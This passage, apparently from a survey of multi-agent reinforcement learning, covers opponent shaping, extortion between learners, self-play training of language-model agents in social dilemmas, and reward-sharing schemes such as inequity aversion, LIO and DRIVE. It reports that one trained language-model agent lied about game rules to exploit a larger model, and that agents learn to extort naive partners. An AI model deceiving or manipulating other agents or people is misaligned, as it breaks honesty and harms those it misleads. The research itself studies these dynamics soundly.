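where A¹ is the advantage for the agent, A² is the advantage for its partner, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, it learns to favour actions that benefit its partner, and if it has done badly, it learns to avoid them.

For example, let β = 1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that helping has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner. If the partner helped on the previous step, giving the agent an advantage of 1, the weight on helping is −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. If the partner defected, giving the agent an advantage of −1, the weight is −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7. The agent therefore learns to help after the partner helps and defect after the partner defects. With β = 0, the weight is −0.5 in both cases, so the agent learns to defect.

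The agent needs its partner's advantages only during training, so the two have to share information about their rewards until training ends.

#### Learning how to learn

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce the learning rule itself. Their method, DUOS, plays a repeated game in matches of 20 rounds. After each match, the network uses the agent's own record of play and its own payoff table to compute a change to the agent's policy. The researchers trained the network over many "lifetimes" of 100 matches, against copies of itself, naive learners that treat their partner as fixed, and agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They then added opponents trained to exploit it. After training, DUOS needs no access to its partner's policy, rewards or learning rule.

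In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, two DUOS agents that start with random policies both cooperate in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. Pairs from different training runs learn in much the same way. However, in training matches between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both players' payoffs rather than its own payoff alone, which gave the network a direct reason to learn mutual cooperation.

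DUOS uses its influence to exploit a naive learner. By the end, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS's policy changed over the matches, not just on the final policy. The next table gives average payoffs over 50 matches. M-FOS and SHAPER are earlier methods that learn to influence a partner over many of its updates. This version of LOLA estimates the partner's policy from the partner's actions.

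| Partner | DUOS earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

Lee and colleagues' full tournament has nine methods, which makes 36 pairings of different methods. Both players earned at least three quarters of the payoff from mutual cooperation in only three of these pairings, all of which included LOLA. In 13 pairings, both players' average payoffs were below 1.5.

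In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, and both players earned at least three quarters of the cooperative payoff in 15 of 21 pairings. Agents that try to influence their partners can therefore coordinate with strangers fairly well, but in the prisoner's dilemma they mostly try to exploit each other.

Some of these methods are also hard to reproduce. In six runs, Lee and colleagues never reproduced Advantage Alignment's published result for small networks in the prisoner's dilemma, although they had to rebuild the method because no code for that experiment was available. In a grid version of Coins, DUOS itself learned a rule almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning.

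### More varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that agents can learn to cooperate without any model of their partner's learning. They trained agents on a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent used a sequence model, a neural network that takes the whole history of the game as input. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random policy with one step of memory, and was not told which kind of partner it had.

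These agents learned to cooperate with each other, even with a standard independent learning algorithm and only their own rewards. Agents that trained only against another learner defected. So did agents that received information about their partner at the start of each game, because they no longer had to work out from its behaviour who they were playing.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps, and they tested each one separately:

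1. An agent that meets many different partners learns to identify its partner's policy during a game and adapt to it.
2. This makes it exploitable. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to *extort* it, by behaving in a way that made cooperation the better choice for the frozen agent while taking the larger share of the payoff for itself.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

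This is some of the most direct evidence that independent learners can find cooperation, because the learning algorithm and the rewards are ordinary and only the memory and the mix of partners have changed. But the game has a single state and two actions, and the two learners train together. Training together is a limitation because, in Lee and colleagues' tournament, extorting agents from different methods often end up near mutual defection.

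### Language-model agents

Training language models on their own rewards seems to remove any advantage they might have from learning about cooperation in human text. Piche and colleagues trained several open models by self-play with a standard reinforcement learning method. In all three games tested, the models' payoffs fell to the level of greedy play or never rose above it. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same with two copies of a small Gemma model, which ended up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

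Trust-and-Split, one of Piche and colleagues' games, has a state that changes from round to round, though the players do not affect it. Two players divide some coins. Each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then propose how much to take. The best joint plan is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Both hands and both proposals become public after the round, so a player can respond to a lie in later rounds.

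The table shows average payoffs per round. The "cooperators" trained on the sum of both players' rewards and the "defectors" on their own.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
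| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents did almost as well against defectors as defectors do against each other. In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained a new selfish agent against them, and the new agent learned to cooperate. When the frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with no training in this game, the new agent learned to exploit it. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

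These results came from one family of models, Qwen-2.5. In three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, training broke down and the output became malformed. Even with Qwen, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The payoff of 41.6 comes from pairing agents with others from the same run, so it doesn't show how agents from different runs would perform together. If we pick two different runs at random, there's a 46% chance that at least one is greedy.

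A language model can also learn to shape its partner's learning. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, one model updated only after its partner had updated several times, so it could learn how its actions affected the partner's training. It learned to exploit the partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same method led to better outcomes for both players in a Stag Hunt and in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with more cooperative incentives. As with DUOS, influencing a partner's learning led to mutual cooperation only where the incentives favoured it.

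More memory doesn't necessarily help either, although the folk theorem relies on memory. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many past rounds language models recall in social dilemmas and reports how often they cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it recalled one round and only 25% when it recalled 80. Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated almost always, however much they recalled. These rates don't show whether the models would punish a defector, and a model that cooperates unconditionally is easy to exploit.

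### Changing the rewards

Designers can also make each agent's reward depend partly on the other agents' rewards. This changes the game rather than finding a cooperative equilibrium of the original one. Mohamed and colleagues' agents, for example, earned far more in Clean Up and Commons Harvest when they also valued others' rewards.

*Inequity aversion*, which Hughes and colleagues introduced to these games in 2018, lowers an agent's reward when payoffs are unequal. With two players, the agent learns from

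own reward − x · (amount it is behind) − y · (amount it is ahead)

In the one-state donation game, a player who defects on a helper gets 3 and the helper gets −1, a difference of 4. The defector's adjusted reward is 3 − 4y, which is below the 2 from mutual help if y is above 1/4. Mutual help is then a strict equilibrium even for agents without memory. Mutual defection is still a strict equilibrium too, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a Stag Hunt.

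The two weights have opposite effects on which equilibrium the agents learn. Helping is worthwhile if the partner helps with a probability above

(1 + 4x)/(4x + 4y)

With x = 0 and y = 1, the threshold is 25%, so agents that start by acting at random would learn to help. With x = y = 0.5, the threshold is 75%, so the same agents would learn to defect. Disliking being ahead makes cooperation easier to learn, but disliking being behind makes helping riskier.

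This cooperation breaks down when the partner cares only about its own reward. Such a partner still gains 1 by defecting, and once it has learned to defect, the inequity-averse agent also does better by defecting.

Another approach is to let agents pay each other. Suppose one player in the same game pays its partner 1.5 each time the partner helps. Helping costs 1, so even a selfish partner without memory gains by helping. The payer gains too, because the help is worth 3 to it. Any payment between 1 and 3 would work. In a method called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), agents learn which actions to pay for and how much to pay. This can work with a partner that learned by another method, but the partner has to count the payments as reward, and the rules have to allow them.

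A learned payment may also stop working if the payoffs change. If all the payoffs in the donation game double, helping costs 2 and a payment of 1.5 is too small. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, but not after the payoffs were rescaled in a way that kept the dilemma intact. Inequity-averse agents did not cooperate in either case, because the method needs careful tuning.

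Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, in which agents exchange reward differences instead of learning a price. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares the report with its own recent average, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from by the difference. In the donation game, suppose a helper has been averaging −1 and its partner has just earned 3 by defecting. The adjustment swaps their rewards, so the defector learns from −1 and the helper from 3. Helping is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and this remains true if the payoffs are rescaled. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE aligns incentives with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they note that this does not guarantee convergence. The method also relies on every agent taking part honestly, because a defector that never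 reports its reward keeps learning from the full 3.
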